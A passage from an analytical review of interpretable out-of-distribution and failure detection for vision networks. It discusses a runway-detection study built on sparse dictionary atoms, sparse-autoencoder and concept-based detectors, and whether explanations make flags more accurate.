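To find out what the features represent, Valentin and colleagues used an algorithm called K-SVD. It approximates each patch vector $z$ as a combination of 512 learned directions, which they call atoms:

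$$z \approx \sum_{j=1}^{512} x_j d_j, \qquad \text{with at most eight of the } x_j \text{ different from zero.}$$

They then separated atoms that represent the runway scene from atoms that represent image style. Their images come from a flight simulator and three sources of aerial or satellite imagery. They call an atom contentful if it is active about equally often in all four sources, because it probably responds to something the sources share, such as runway markings. They call an atom stylistic if it is active mostly in one source, because it probably responds to colours or textures specific to that source. They split the atoms at the median variation across sources, so half are contentful by construction. An atom that responds to something irrelevant that all four sources share, such as clear skies, will wrongly count as contentful.

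They measured how much the output layer relies on each atom by

$$\text{reliance}_j = \lVert W d_j \rVert \; \mathbb{E}\,|x_j|,$$

where $W$ contains the output layer's weights. This is high if the output layer is sensitive to the atom and the atom is often strongly active. Contentful atoms accounted for 82% of the total.

Valentin and colleagues call an input out-of-model-scope if its internal representation lacks the contentful features that the output layer relies on. Guérin and colleagues had used the term for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The two definitions can classify the same input differently, because a network may detect all the features of a runway and still misplace a corner.

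Their detector finds the atoms active in a summary of the whole image, weighted towards the patches that the output layer uses. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the image is in scope:

$$\hat p_{\text{in scope}} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\ \beta_j \ge 0,$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if atom $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An active atom can only raise the probability, so a low value means that too few of the expected atoms are present. A penalty on the weights removes most atoms from the formula. In one version, 34 remained and the AUROC was 0.96.

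That figure comes from separating crops that contain the runway from crops of the same images with all four runway corners outside the frame. Like outlier labels, these labels depend on what is in the crop rather than on the network's error in pixels. Predictions on the second kind of crop are always wrong, but predictions on the first kind can also be badly wrong. Valentin and colleagues note that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated aircraft position by hundreds of metres. The network's median error on ordinary test images was 1.9 pixels, so perhaps close to half the images labelled "in scope" have errors that large. The experiment doesn't test whether the detector can find those images.

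The researchers also trained the logistic regression on examples of both kinds of crop, so it selected atoms that indicate whether a runway is present. About 22% of the selected atoms were stylistic. The detector therefore only approximates the researchers' definition of scope.

Valentin and colleagues compare features with actual error only at the level of whole networks. A network pretrained on other images had a median error of 1.9 pixels, and one trained from scratch had 3.2. Contentful atoms accounted for 82% of reliance in the first and 80% in the second, a difference within the noise, and they acknowledge that reliance can't explain the gap in error. They did not compare their detector with a distance-based one. To test it against per-input error, they could calculate the Spearman correlation between its score and the pixel error on ordinary test images, then do the same for a Mahalanobis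 distance on the same features.

### Does an explanation make a flag more accurate?

More recent detectors have outperformed distance-based ones on some outlier tests, but not necessarily because their features are interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which convert a layer's features into a long list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero for any image. Ideally, each number represents one recognisable concept. The confidence score is the cosine similarity between an image's list and the average list for its predicted class, averaged over several layers.

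On an ImageNet vision transformer, this score had an average AUROC of 92.4% on new classes, compared with 89.4% for the Mahalanobis score. On a ResNet-50, it beat ViM by only 0.3 points. Some of the benefit may come from using several layers, since the nearest-neighbour score also improved substantially when Karmacharya and colleagues computed it with intermediate layers.

The concept names do not affect the score, because a vision-language model adds them afterwards. Applying the same rotation to every feature vector would mix the concepts together and make the features unreadable, but it would leave every cosine similarity, and so every flag, unchanged. Readability therefore does not improve the AUROC, although the sparse features may well be better for detection than the original ones.

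In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) use concepts more directly. They add the predicted class's typical concepts to the features of a medical image and measure how much the logit for that class changes. A large change suggests that the concepts were missing. This method beat the Mahalanobis score on retinal scans (AUROC 93.7% against 90.2%) and tissue images (95.3% against 93.5%), but lost on endoscopy images (79.6% against 84.1%), for which there was much less training data. These tests also used outlier labels.

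A clinician examined some of the images and confirmed that OOD images with confident predictions lacked the typical features of the predicted class. Chhetri and colleagues had selected those images because the relevant concepts were barely active, so the check supports their interpretation of the concepts but can't be used to estimate how often a missing concept accompanies an error.

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) comes closest to testing the premise on actual errors. To detect misclassifications, its score ranks how strongly an image activates several human-readable concepts for each class. The paper reports that this reduces the false-positive rate by 3.7% on ImageNet and 9% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. This is evidence that concepts can help find errors. However, several signals per class might help even if nobody could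 interpret them, so the improvement alone doesn't show that readability made the score more accurate.

Explanations may still help people review flagged inputs. A reviewer who learns that the detector found no runway markings can look for them in the image and decide whether to trust the prediction. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggested a user study to test whether explanations make people more willing to accept a detector. Researchers could also measure how accurately people review the same flagged inputs with and without explanations, by counting the wrong predictions they catch and the correct ones they discard.
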